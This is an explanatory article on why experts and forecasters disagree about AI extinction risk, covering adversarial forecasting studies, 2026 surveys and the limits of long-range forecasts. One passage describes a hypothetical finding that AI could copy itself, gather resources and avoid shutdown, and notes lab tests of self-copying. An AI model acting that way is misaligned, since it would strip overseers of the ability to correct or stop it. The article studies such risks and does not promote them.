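*Why They Disagree* (2025), which used an algorithm to compare arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast, also found that people disagree about AI risk mainly because their causal beliefs and forecasts differ, rather than their morals. Evidence should help settle such disagreements, so Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants which events by 2030 would change their minds.

The event that would bring the most pairs of opponents closer was a finding by METR or a similar organisation that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median worried participant 25%. Learning the answer would remove only about 5% of a typical pair's disagreement. One sceptic, called Kim, said that this finding would raise their estimate from 0.02% to 5%, because an AI that spread like a virus could be very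 hard to find. Laboratory tests have since shown models copying themselves, but have not shown them surviving determined attempts to remove them.

### Newer estimates

Most newer figures cover shorter periods. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He was responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had accused AI companies of gambling with humanity's future.

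That month the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that its sample isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

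*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a larger study with a much lower threshold for harm, surveyed 272 experts in several rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual, counting one million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so these estimates are very weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

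In late spring 2026, FRI also asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's version of a Bloomberg article. That would be worse than any war in history but could leave more than seven billion people alive.

### How far to trust the numbers

FRI chose its 22 participants because they disagreed, so the 20% and 0.12% medians don't represent expert opinion in general. With 11 people in a group, the median is also one person's answer. If the worried participant who finished at 20% had dropped out, the group's median would have been 24%.

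Very small probabilities are especially unreliable. One sceptic admitted to changing the number of zeros in a forecast "with very little in the way of logic", and another doubled their own because most people had given higher numbers.

Participants could also reverse an answer after more thought. The worried group at first treated two deadly AI incidents by 2030, the second worse than the first, as a strong sign of danger, but that was after about ten minutes of thought. After about an hour, the median participant thought such incidents would lower the risk of existential catastrophe.

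Nobody knows whether people can forecast this far ahead. Most forecasting research covers questions that resolve within two years. Some covers 25 years, but 1,000 years is 40 times as long. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be open to disproof (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, 2026).

Even a ten-year forecast is hard to test, partly because nobody would be left to check it if humanity went extinct. Survival may also be weak evidence. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade and another gives 0.1%, and we initially think each is equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, we should be only about 53% confident in the second person, because both thought survival was likely.

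Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and many have underestimated its speed. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the progress on AI benchmarks that occurred.

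This weakens one reader's claim, in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), that a complicated argument probably isn't good enough if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. Those people earned their records mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics, and they still made large errors about AI. But the errors were about how soon AI would acquire certain abilities. The sceptics already expected powerful AI this century, so if it arrived early, they would have reason to bring forward their date of 2450, but not necessarily to think that AI would want to kill anyone.
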